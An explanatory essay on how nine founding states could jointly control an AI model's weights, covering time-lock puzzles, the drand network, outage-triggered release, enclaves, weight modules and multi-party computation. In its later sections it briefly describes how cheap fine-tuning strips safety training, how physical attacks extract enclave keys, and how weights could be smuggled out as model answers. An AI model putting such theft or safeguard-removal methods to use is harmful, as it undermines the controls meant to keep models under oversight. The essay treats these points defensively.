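Even if keyholders can read every request perfectly, they can still break a promise to release a model. Suppose the founders agree in 2026 to open a model to all nine of them in 2036. Under the six-of-nine rule, any four can prevent this by doing nothing. The founders could instead make the release automatic, so that a long calculation, an outside network or a group of observers supplies the data key without another vote. They would then depend on fast chips staying rare, on the people who run the network, or on the observers who report the facts.

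### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle hides a key behind a calculation with a known number of steps, each of which needs the result of the previous one. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, explain why a deliberately short encryption key would not reliably delay decryption. One computer might need ten years to try every key, but a thousand computers could divide the keys among themselves and finish in about four days.

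Their puzzle uses repeated squaring instead. The maker multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses the number of squarings, t. To lock the data key K, the maker publishes n, t and

C = K + 2^(2^t) (modulo n).

With p = 11, q = 23 and t = 10, n is 253. The solver starts from 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 253:

2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71

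If C is 91, the data key is 91 − 71 = 20. A second computer would not speed this up, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one. Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to divide the work, except to a small degree within each squaring. Researchers later proved that, for a restricted class of algorithms, finding any shortcut is as hard as factoring n.

The maker needs a shortcut to create the puzzle. Powers of 2 modulo n repeat after (p − 1)(q − 1) steps, here 220. The exponent 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220, so the maker can calculate 2^144 modulo n and also get 71. With numbers of realistic size, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications instead of trillions.

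The founders would therefore have to trust the maker to erase p and q. If the United States made the puzzle and kept p and q, it could open the model whenever it liked. The other founders would also want proof that the puzzle hides the right key and opens on time. Mao (2000), in *Time-Lock Puzzle with Examinable Evidence of Unlocking Time*, treats proof of the opening time as an obvious requirement. A large quantum computer could factor n and open the puzzle almost at once.

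### The 35-year puzzle that lasted 20

In April 1999, Ronald Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of a computer science laboratory at MIT. He meant it to take about 35 years to solve. According to The Register, the solution requires 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 616-digit number.

Rivest (1999), in *Program to create "Time-Lock Puzzle" for LCS35 Time Capsule*, assumed that a computer of the day could do 3,000 squarings a second. The puzzle would have taken about 840 years at that speed, so the 35-year estimate depended on chips becoming much faster.

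They improved more than he expected. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the answer on 15 April 2019 with an ordinary Intel processor. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* says this took three and a half years, while Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, says three years and three months. Either way, Fabrot averaged over 700,000 squarings a second. A team finished on 10 May after only two months. It used a new squaring method on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for a particular task, and averaged about 15 million squarings a second.

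Nobody had found a way to skip any of the squarings. Rivest said the challenge of doing 80 trillion of them "remains unbroken", but the resources needed for each one had fallen much further than he had predicted. His replacement puzzle uses 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many, and should last at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

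For the founders, the same uncertainty would decide when the model opens. A lock meant to last ten years at 15 million squarings a second needs about 4.7 quadrillion of them:

| Squarings per second | Time to open the lock |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 100 years |
| 15 million | 10 years |
| 150 million | 1 year |
| 1.5 billion | 5 weeks |

A chip ten times as fast would therefore open a ten-year lock in one year. The designers could allow for such a chip by requiring ten times as many squarings, but if the chip never arrived, the lock would last a century.

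The delay also counts down only while somebody is computing. If the founders waited five years before starting, and chips had not improved, the model would open in year 15. They would need to run the same calculation on several machines in different countries, in case one failed or its host switched it off.

The worst problem for a shared model is that the solver with the fastest chip gets the key first and does not have to tell anyone. A puzzle meant to stop one state from withholding the model could give the state with the best chip industry exclusive access to it for months or years.

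Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles were best suited to delays of under a month. The founders could use a short puzzle to enforce the three-day wait after six approvals. Six shares would recover the puzzle instead of the data key, and solving it for the key would take about 3.9 trillion squarings. An attacker with copies of six shares would also have to wait, but a chip ten times as fast would cut the wait to about seven hours.

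### Locking a file to a future round

Where exact timing matters, Rivest and colleagues preferred trusted agents that each publish a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour. A user splits a key with secret sharing and has each agent encrypt one share under a secret that the agent will publish later. Anyone can recover the key once enough agents have published those secrets.

A network called drand now does something similar. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, runs it to produce public random numbers, which people use for lotteries and blockchains. At fixed intervals, the operators jointly sign the current round number, and nobody can predict the signature without a quorum of their key shares. On the newer networks a round lasts three seconds, so anyone can work out which round will fall at midnight on 1 January 2036.

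Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, in *tlock*, use each round's signature as a decryption key. Their method needs a pairing, an operation e that multiplies hidden exponents, so that e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). In the notation of the earlier ElGamal example:

1. The operators generate a private key s in shares and publish g^s.
2. To lock a data key K until round N, the user turns N into a group element H with a hash function and picks a random number r. The user stores g^r and hides K with a mask made from e(g^s, H)^r.
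3. When round N arrives, the operators publish their signature, H^s.
4. Anyone can now calculate e(g^r, H^s). This equals the value in step 2, because both are e(g, H)^(rs), so it removes the mask and gives K.

If s is 7 and r is 2, both sides come to e(g, H)^14. The operators do no work for individual files and do not know which files exist. An operator would have to stop the whole round to block the founders' model, and all the network's other users would notice.

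However, the signature is public, so a thief who had copied the encrypted weights could decrypt them on the same day as the founders. Gailly and colleagues describe a remedy in which the user first encrypts the message for a chosen recipient and then time-locks the result. The encrypting machine could do this nine times, once with each founder's public key.

### Trusting the operators

Gailly and colleagues describe a network of 23 nodes, 13 of which had to sign. Any 13 working together could calculate today the signature for a round in 2036 and open the file without leaving a trace. drand's *Security Model* states that an attacker with a quorum of shares can calculate every future value. If 11 nodes refused or went offline, the other 12 could not sign, and the release would be delayed until at least one of the 11 rejoined.

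drand has fewer independent operators than nodes. In March 2023, 18 organisations ran 21 nodes (drand, 2023). The project's website now lists 15 organisations. Attackers might also need far fewer break-ins than the number of nodes in a quorum, as in the cryptocurrency thefts. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a flaw, introduced in June 2024 and fixed in February 2025, that let one operator give commands to the others' nodes. A rogue operator could have reshared the key repeatedly, removing other members and lowering the quorum each time, until it could recover the whole key alone. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the flaw on a major network, because the attack would have been obvious.

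A long lock works only if the network keeps running until the release date, and one of drand's networks lasted less than two years. In March 2023 the League launched fastnet, its first main network that supported tlock. Developers then discovered that its signatures did not follow a technical standard. This was not a security flaw, but *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`* (Romailler, 2023) announced that the operators had voted to retire the network and delete their shares. Once the shares were deleted, nobody would be able to open a file locked to a later date. The League could not warn all the users because it did not know who they were. It first planned to shut the network down in December 2023 and later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move.

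If the founders had used fastnet for a ten-year lock, automatic release would have become impossible after 20 months. Protocol Labs, which had maintained drand for four years, has since moved the team into a private company called Randamu. McClurg says the project has struggled to pay for security audits. A large quantum computer would break tlock, as it would ElGamal.

The founders could run their own network, with each operating one node and six nodes needed to sign. They would no longer depend on volunteers, but four founders could again block the release by switching off their nodes. Outside operators are useful here because they have no stake in the model.

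### Release after an event

The allies who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have needed a release triggered by the cut-off, whenever it happened. A calculation cannot detect such an event. *Time-lock encryption* gives the example of a leaker who wants embarrassing files to open if somebody kills him, and says it is hard to imagine how mathematics could detect the killing.

**Signed statements** rely on agreed observers to confirm that a condition has been met. Gailly and colleagues show that a network can sign a description of a condition instead of a round number. The user locks the data key to a sentence such as "service has stopped for 30 days", and the observers' joint signature on that sentence unlocks it. Until they sign, no one has to store the data key. Randamu has offered a test network for conditional decryption, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Randamu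 Launches "drand dcrypt" Testnet*, but a test network is far from something states could rely on.

**A missed signal** can also trigger the release. In this arrangement, called a dead man's switch, the depositor sends a signed message every day, and the release begins if the messages stop. A time lock alone is enough for bitcoin. drand suggests that owners lock their private key to a future date and give the locked file to their heirs. An owner who is still alive as the date approaches can move the coins to a new key. A depositor cannot postpone the release of model weights this way, because the other founders already have the encrypted file, and a new lock with a later date would not cancel the old one. A missed signal therefore requires custodians who withhold something needed to decrypt the weights until the messages stop.

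**Witness encryption** would not need observers or custodians to hold a key. The user encrypts a message to a mathematical statement, and anyone with a proof of the statement, called a witness, can decrypt it. The statement could be that a valid blockchain of a certain length exists, so the message would become decryptable at roughly the time the chain reached that length. Gailly and colleagues cite such a time lock based on Bitcoin, but it relied on multilinear maps, a mathematical tool that nobody had yet built securely. Other theoretical constructions avoid that tool but are far too slow to use, so general witness encryption is still a research topic in 2026.

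The practical special case uses signed statements, with the observers' signature as the witness. Even a perfect general scheme would probably need something similar, because somebody would still have to record the fact that Japan has lost service in a form that a proof can use.

### A guarantee that opens after 30 days

Suppose the US hosts the model's only service, and the eight other founders want a guarantee that they can decrypt the weights if the US cuts them off for 30 days. They appoint seven monitoring organisations in seven countries as observers. Five of the seven must sign before the eight founders can decrypt the weights.

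The observers send test prompts every hour through ordinary accounts in each allied country. A day counts as an outage in a country if fewer than half of the prompts get a usable answer. The guarantee opens if at least four of the eight countries have 30 outage days within any 60-day period. If the 30 days had to be consecutive, the US could cut the service for 29 days, restore it for one and start again. With the 60-day rule, that pattern would open the guarantee on day 31.

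The June 2026 suspension lasted 19 days, so it would not have triggered the guarantee. Another 11 days without service soon afterwards would have triggered it.

*False alarms.* A single missed monthly signal from the depositor would be a poor trigger. If the official or machine responsible had a 1% chance of failing to send it each month, the chance of at least one accidental release would be 11% in a year and 70% in ten years. Unrelated accidents are much less likely to cause thirty separate outage days. The remaining danger is a lasting fault in something the observers share. If all seven used the same testing software and an update broke it, five could sincerely report an outage that never happened.

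A founder that wanted the weights could fake an outage by blocking the service at its own border. Since the guarantee requires outages in four countries, the founder would need three partners or an attack on the data centre itself. To expose fake outages, the observers could also test through satellite links and from countries outside the project. The US could hide a real cut-off by keeping the service running but replacing the model with a much weaker one, so the observers should grade the answers for quality and compare them with earlier ones.

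*Disputed facts.* If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality in June, an American in Tokyo would have kept access while Japanese users lost it, and the two sides could have argued over whether the service in Japan had stopped. The test accounts should therefore belong to citizens of the country in question. It also seems better for the rule to ignore why service stopped and give the US time to restore it. If hackers disable the data centre and the US is working to restore it, the allies may not need the weights at all, but an exception for accidents would let the US describe any cut-off as an accident.

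*Jamming.* What happens when messages fail to arrive determines who has a reason to block them.

| Arrangement | If the messages stop | Who gains from blocking them | How someone could lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The depositor's signal keeps the guarantee closed | It opens | The allies | The depositor keeps signalling after cutting off the allies |
| The observers' statement opens it | It stays closed | The depositor | Five observers report a false outage |
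| The observers' daily reports of normal service keep it closed | It opens | The allies | Enough observers report normal service during a cut-off |

The second arrangement looks safest, because the allies can deliver a blocked statement later, but nobody can take back weights that were opened by mistake. The statement is also hard to block for long, because its signature is under 100 bytes and an official could read it out over the telephone or carry it on paper.

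The US would do better to put pressure on the observers. Release requires signatures from five of the seven, so three refusals would block it, and no more than two observers should be within reach of American law. If the US had an independent 10% chance of silencing each observer, it would block the release 2.6% of the time. An ally with the same chance of corrupting each observer would get the five false signatures it needs about 0.02% of the time. If four signatures were required instead of five, both figures would be 0.27%.

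Because the joint signature is the key, the observers need to announce their findings before they sign. They could issue a warning after 20 outage days and a formal finding after 30, then wait seven days. If the US restored full service within that week, they would not sign.

### Giving up the power to stop

Automatic release protects the allies only because nobody can stop it. A human quorum can respond to unforeseen events, such as one of the founders coming under the control of a hostile government by 2036. If the model turned out to be dangerous, even a unanimous vote could not withdraw a data key time-locked to a public network. The permanent fallback permissions for chips have the same drawback.

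The threat of release also gives the US, as depositor, a reason to keep the service running, because a long cut-off would end its exclusive control of the weights. The threat is credible because carrying it out does not depend on the allies' resolve. But in a crisis it also sets a deadline for both sides, and the observers could release the weights by mistake while diplomats are still negotiating.

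I would expect most governments to want some way of stopping a release, which leads to mixed designs.

### Release that a quorum can postpone

Nobody can postpone a plain time lock, because every copy of the locked file opens on the original date. The founders can postpone a release only if someone withholds a second piece of the key.

The encrypting machine could split the data key into two numbers, A and B, that add up to it. It locks A to the first round of 2036 on a public network. It splits B among five custodians outside the project, such as central banks in neutral countries, so that any three custodians can recover it. On the release date, the custodians send B to all nine founders unless they have received a postponement order.

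Neither group could open the model early without the other. If the network and the custodians each had an independent 1% chance of leaking their piece, the chance of both leaking would be 0.01%. But either group could prevent the release, so if each had a 1% chance of failing on the day, the release would fail about 2% of the time. The founders should therefore keep their ordinary key shares, so that six of them could still open the model if the network shut down as fastnet did.

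The number of signatures required on a postponement order determines how much of their old power to withhold the model the founders regain. If four were enough, any four founders could keep the model closed, as they can under the ordinary rule. If five were enough, the Five Eyes could do so alone. Requiring six avoids both problems and is no harder to meet than the ordinary quorum.

A founder that wanted the release could try to keep the order from reaching the custodians. At least three of the five must receive it, because the other two cannot recover B between them. The custodians should contact all nine capitals before the date and compare the answers.

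Each order could last 90 days, with six signatures needed for each of the first four orders and eight for any later one. The higher requirement would stop six founders from postponing the release forever, but it would also let two founders force the release of a model that the other seven consider dangerous, by refusing to sign a later order. The founders could reduce that risk by letting seven of them order the custodians to destroy B, which would end the automatic release and leave the model under the ordinary six-of-nine rule.

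The US should have no part in postponing a release under the 30-day guarantee, since its own cut-off would have triggered the release. Instead, six of the eight allies could sign to postpone it for two weeks at a time. Any three allies that still wanted the weights could then block a postponement, so the US would have to restore service or persuade at least six of the governments it had cut off to wait.

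## Using the weights, and why decryption cannot be undone

The founders can postpone a release only while they hold something the user needs. Once anyone has the readable weights, the founders have nothing left to withhold.

### What a later vote can change

Suppose that one of the model's weights is 5 and the data key is 20. Adding them gives the encrypted weight, 25. Six founders recover the key, and a machine in Texas subtracts it from 25 to get 5. The next day the founders regret their decision. They refresh their shares, encrypt the weight again under a new key, 9, which gives 14, and destroy every share of both keys. These steps affect who can turn 25 or 14 back into 5, but the machine in Texas already has the 5 and no longer needs a key. Real ciphers are more complicated, but the result is the same.

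Whoever has the file can also alter it. A group including Bengio and Hadfield-Menell warns, in a study of open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights), that people can modify such models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. Removing the safeguards takes little effort. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. Gomes also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples can do this in minutes. Microsoft and NVIDIA say such changes can weaken a model's protections without reducing its performance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

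The 2024 experiment also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers retrain through an online service without giving them the weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore does not protect the safeguards if users can retrain the model. The founders would have to control retraining separately.

If the founders regret a decryption, they can still withhold the next version or restrict chip sales. But one server with eight NVIDIA H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 500-gigabyte model. A chip shortage that might stop a state from serving millions of users would not stop a weapons laboratory from running the model.

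### Where the nine founders' model would be readable

Suppose the nine-founder project serves its model from 2,000 such servers, half of them in the United States, where Forethought would put half the data centres. Each server holds the whole model in memory while it runs, so there would be 1,000 readable copies on American soil. The six-of-nine rule would protect only the encrypted copies stored in the nine capitals.

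The shares would still stop thieves from reading the stored copies and give the allies a fallback. The founders would also get a new vote on each version, provided no host had kept a readable copy from training.

Ordinary security measures would have to protect the running copies. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, which a company could introduce within six to 12 months. A government that controls the building is much harder to defend against, and it may employ the guards.

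The alternative is to let members use the model without giving any of them the file. Several designs attempt this, and they differ greatly in speed and in how close they are to working.

### Releasing the key only to approved enclaves

An enclave can keep the weights hidden from the machine's operator while the model runs. *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, OpenMined's submission to a US government agency, suggested using an enclave for shared control. A company, a regulator and an ethics committee would govern the model, and the enclave would allow a use only if two of the three approved. OpenMined said most of the components existed but the complete system did not.

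The Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is an open standard for one part of such a system. It lets a developer send encrypted weights to a customer and specify which machines may decrypt them. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a key broker checks the enclave's attestation report, much as the two sides did in the Google pilot, and also checks whether anyone has revoked the certificates. The developer can require a report from the GPU as well. The broker sends the data key only if everything meets the developer's conditions, and encrypts it so that only the approved program can read it.

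The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. This will stop a model that is already running only if the program in the enclave erases the weights when its permission ends, so the founders would have to inspect that program as carefully as the chip.

A single broker would have the complete data key, so the founders should divide the broker's job among their nine HSMs, as in the test of a deposit. In daily use, the founders would also have to approve every restart and every new server. Their devices could automatically approve machines on an agreed list.

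All 91 of OPAQUE's public tests pass, but they check only the logic of the procedure, using made-up certificates, and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but a builder would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

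The speed depends on where the calculation happens. *SpliTEE* (2026) tested models with 3 and 4 billion weights and reports that an enclave on an ordinary processor was 14 times slower than an unprotected GPU. The same kind of processor without an enclave was 13 times slower, so nearly all the delay came from not using a GPU. *SecureInfer* (2025) splits the work between an enclave and a GPU, which takes about twice as long as using a GPU alone. Enclaves that include the GPU should be faster still, and OpenMined claims they perform comparably to standard chips.

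The founders' model would need several GPUs, so the protection also has to cover the connections between them. In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* noted that GPU enclaves did not yet support this, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation of GPUs would.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

Enclaves are weakest against an attacker with physical access to the server, and the attacks that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 start from such access. For example, an attacker can tap the connection between the processor and its memory and use the intercepted traffic to recover protected data, or even the key that signs the processor's reports. OPAQUE refers to research on physical attacks but does not claim to have solved the problem.

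A stolen signing key is worse than a leak from one machine. As Help Net Security explains, a valid signature does not show whether it came from the chip or from an attacker who had extracted the key. The attacker could use the key to sign a false report that an ordinary computer is an approved enclave. All nine HSMs would accept the signature and send their shares, so extracting one chip's key would be enough to get the weights, however many founders had to approve.

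Revoking the chip's certificate prevents a second theft but does not recover the first copy. The founders can make the first theft harder in three ways:

- **Accept only listed chips.** The nine HSMs would refuse reports from any chip that the founders had not inspected and registered.
- **Watch the machines.** Inspectors from at least two other founders would stay in each building, and a server that went offline without explanation would lose its registration.
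- **Require two signatures.** The processor and the GPU would both have to sign, preferably with chips from different makers, so that one extracted key was not enough.

These measures work best against a hostile employee or a small company. A host government can remove the inspectors, take a server apart and use the results before the other founders agree on a response. Shared control through enclaves therefore seems much safer if the host has little reason to break the agreement.

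### Modules that hold the weights

A secure weight module would be like an HSM for the entire model. The encrypted weights would go in once, and after that the module would only accept questions and return answers. It would have no command for exporting the weights, and opening its case would erase them.

*AI Security Priorities* draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It ranks the use of enclaves to protect AI systems fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. It describes the module as something to "design and build", so the founders could not buy one ready-made.

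A weight module would also be much harder to build than an HSM, which protects a few short keys with a small processor. It would have to enclose hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, several powerful chips and their cooling, and technicians could not open it for repairs.

Limiting how fast data can leave the module would provide some protection even if its software had a flaw. If a module could send out at most 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, an attacker who exploited a flaw to disguise the weights as answers would need about 145 days to extract 500 gigabytes, compared with under seven minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection. But an attacker who controlled 10,000 modules could take a different part of the file from each and finish in about 21 minutes, so the limit would have to apply to the combined output of the whole building.

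No module can prevent a user from learning from the model's answers. A founder could collect millions of them and train its own model to imitate the original. The copy would probably be worse, but the founders' rules would not apply to it.

### Chips that decrypt only for named devices

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the small processor that supervises each AI chip could also encrypt the weights before they leave the chip's enclosure, so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

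The founders could list the public key of every approved device and encrypt the data key separately for each. With ML-KEM, a list of 10,000 devices would add only about 16 megabytes to the file. Adding a device would take six signatures. Inspectors would have to check every entry, because a founder that slipped an ordinary computer's public key onto the list would get the data key.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an arrangement that suits the allies particularly well. A leading state could place its model on devices controlled by a second state, which would get "irrevocable private black box access". The second state could ask the model anything, and the first could not see the questions or cut off access. But the second state could not copy the weights, change them or remove the safeguards.

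In the nine-founder plan, each ally could keep such devices on its own territory and use the model without ever having the file. As with the permanent fallback rules for chips, the other founders could never withdraw the model. Each ally's government would also have the devices for years and might try to open them.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the supervising processor to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding a separate device to existing chips would be quicker, but the device might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

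The eventual cost of the hardware is unknown. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong political support.

### Running the model on shares

The other approach, multi-party computation, needs no trusted chip. Several servers each hold shares of the weights and calculate the answer together, so the readable file never exists.

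Suppose again that the shared number is a weight of 7, split into three random numbers, 20, 6 and 12, that add up to 7 modulo 31. Each server holds one of them. The model must multiply the weight by an input of 4, so the servers each multiply their own number by 4 and get 18, 24 and 17. These add up to 28 modulo 31, which is 7 × 4, and no server has seen the 7. The servers keep the result in shares for the next step, because anyone who knew both the 4 and the 28 could work out the weight.

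Multiplying a shared weight by a known input is easy. If the input is secret too, the servers have to exchange messages or use specially prepared random numbers. A language model also has steps more complex than multiplication, such as turning scores into percentages, which can take many rounds of messages.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models and similar networks on hidden data. The largest model anyone had run with conventional protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. Many of the systems hide a company's weights from its customers but leave them with the company, so they would not help the founders.

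Among these systems, PUMA uses three servers that hold shares, and SIGMA uses two servers and a dealer that prepares one-time keys for them. The figures for the larger models are projections by Das and colleagues.

| | 7–13 billion weights (measured) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA: time per token | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| PUMA: data sent per token | 2.1 GB | 21 GB | 119 GB |
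| SIGMA: time per token, without preparation | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| SIGMA: data sent per token | 12–19 GB | 58 GB | 188 GB |
| SIGMA: one-time keys | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |

PUMA would take about 54 days to produce a 500-token answer from a model with 405 billion weights. SIGMA would take a little over two days, plus the time to create and deliver the keys. An ordinary server running a 70-billion-weight model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. Das and colleagues estimate the overhead for a model of that size at 1,000 to 100,000 times.

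The founders' conditions would be worse than those in the table. PUMA's three servers shared a very fast local network, but the founders would want theirs in different countries, so every exchange of messages would take longer. They might also want more than three servers. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports tests of two small neural networks in which going from two participants to four roughly doubled the calculation time for one network and quadrupled it for the other, even without network delays.

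Most of the systems also assume that every participant follows the agreed steps and only tries to learn from what it sees. Das and colleagues counted 55 such systems and four designed for participants who cheat. Under a six-of-nine rule, the founders would need protection against five cheating members, which takes more computation.

Researchers are still making progress. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports cutting the time for BERT-large, a small language model, by about 26% compared with SIGMA. A thousandfold speedup would take 24 successive improvements of that size. For now, the founders could use multi-party computation for a small model that answers a few very sensitive questions, but not for the main model.

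### Pieces that stop fitting together

A faster method is to cut the model into pieces and give each piece to a different operator. The first operator runs the question through its layers and passes the result to the second, and so on. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier system of this kind that ran a model with 70 billion weights at up to six tokens a second. However, an operator that moved from piece to piece could eventually copy them all.

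The method changes the pieces so that copies from different times do not work together. Suppose the first operator multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. The first operator picks a random number, 2, and shares it with the second. The first doubles its weight to 12, the second halves its weight to 2.5, and both delete the 2. The model still multiplies by 30. Later they repeat the process with 5, which changes the weights to 60 and 0.5. An attacker who copied the 12 before this change and the 0.5 after it would have a model that multiplies by 6 instead of 30.

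With single numbers, the attacker could easily correct the mismatch. The real method uses large random tables of numbers. For a model with about a billion weights, each table has over four million entries.

Long and colleagues tested this on two models with about 0.5 and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models performed as well as before, as long as the operators kept a high-precision copy of their pieces. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the response time, 0.1% to the data sent and 10% to the GPU memory. Retraining a model assembled from pieces from different times took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch.

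That would deter a volunteer with a few computers, but perhaps not a state. If the founders' model cost $1.1 billion to train, 60% would be $660 million. The experiment also gives little evidence of how the percentage would change for a model hundreds of times larger.

The security depends on every attacker having only a small share of the machines. The paper's formulas can be applied to ten pieces, with three copies of each, assigned at random to the available machines every 30 seconds. In that case, an attacker with 1% of the machines has about a 0.004% chance of collecting a matching set within a year. An attacker with half of them, which could be the American position in the nine-founder plan, has a 98% chance within 90 seconds.

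The founders could assign the pieces by treaty instead. To let any six run the model but no five, they would need the same arrangement as with the padlocks, with 126 pieces, four founders holding each piece, and 56 pieces per founder. Five shares in Shamir's scheme reveal nothing, but five colluding founders would have all but one of these pieces. They could keep those fixed and train a replacement for the missing one, probably at a small part of the original cost. Even two founders would have 72% of the model. The regular changes would not help, because the colluders could copy their pieces at the same moment.

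The tests were simulations on a single machine and did not cover timing attacks. Long and colleagues also warn that their method prevents anyone from inspecting the weights or disabling the model. The founders would have to finish any search for backdoors before splitting the model.

### Stopping misuse and cutting a member off

All of these designs except the permanent black box can require continuing approval. An enclave or chip can require a new licence every month, and servers that calculate on shares can stop before generating the next token. If a member starts using the model to plan an attack, the others can cut off access, a power the founders would lose by decrypting the file.

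They can also stop a member that has done nothing wrong. A chip checks only whether it has enough signatures, so a refusal over a trade dispute would have the same effect as one over a weapons programme. With daily licences, a large enough group of founders could end a member's access almost as abruptly as Anthropic did in June 2026.

If a renewal takes four signatures, as suggested earlier, and a founder may sign for its own data centre, that founder needs only three others to sign. Any founder with three allies is therefore protected, whether it is innocent or guilty.

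The length of the licence has the same double effect. With a 90-day licence, a founder can misuse the model for up to 90 days after the others decide to stop it, and an innocent founder has up to 90 days to negotiate or find another model. If a dispute as long as the 19-day suspension began at a random point in the 90 days, the founder would have a 79% chance of getting through it without interruption. Issuing a new 90-day licence every 30 days would always leave the founder at least 60 days, but the other founders would then always need at least 60 days to stop misuse.

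Different models could have different rules. The permanent fallback would suit a version with well-tested safeguards, since being cut off would probably be the greater danger. For a version that could help design weapons, short licences seem worth the risk of a cut-off. The devices would have to keep the two versions apart, and a founder that received the readable weights of either would no longer be bound by that version's rule.

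The host of a machine can always switch off its power, regardless of the licence terms. The table therefore applies to members using machines on their own territory, unless otherwise noted.

| Design | Can the others stop misuse later? | Can the others cut a member off? | Cost in speed | State of development | What the founders must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable weights for every member | No | No | None | In use for open-weight models | Every member |
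| Readable weights in one host's data centres | Only the host can | Yes, the host can | None | Ordinary practice | The host |
| Enclaves with expiring approval | Yes, unless someone extracts the weights | Yes | Small with GPU enclaves, according to OpenMined | Parts work; the custody standard is a developer preview | The chip makers, the program and everyone who can handle the machines |
| Secure weight module | Only if its approval expires | Only if its approval expires | Unknown | Still to be designed | The maker and the enclosure |
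| Named devices with permanent approval | No, beyond the built-in safeguards | No | Unknown | 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin | The enclosure, in the hands of each member |
| Named devices with expiring licences | Yes | Yes | Unknown | The same | The enclosure and the founders who sign |
| Multi-party computation | Yes, at the next token | Yes | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | Research, on models of up to 13 billion weights | That too few servers collude to recover the weights |
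| Changing, incompatible pieces | Yes, if every holder of one piece refuses | Yes, in the same way | About 3%, without real network delays | Simulated on models of up to about 1 billion weights | That the members do not pool their pieces |
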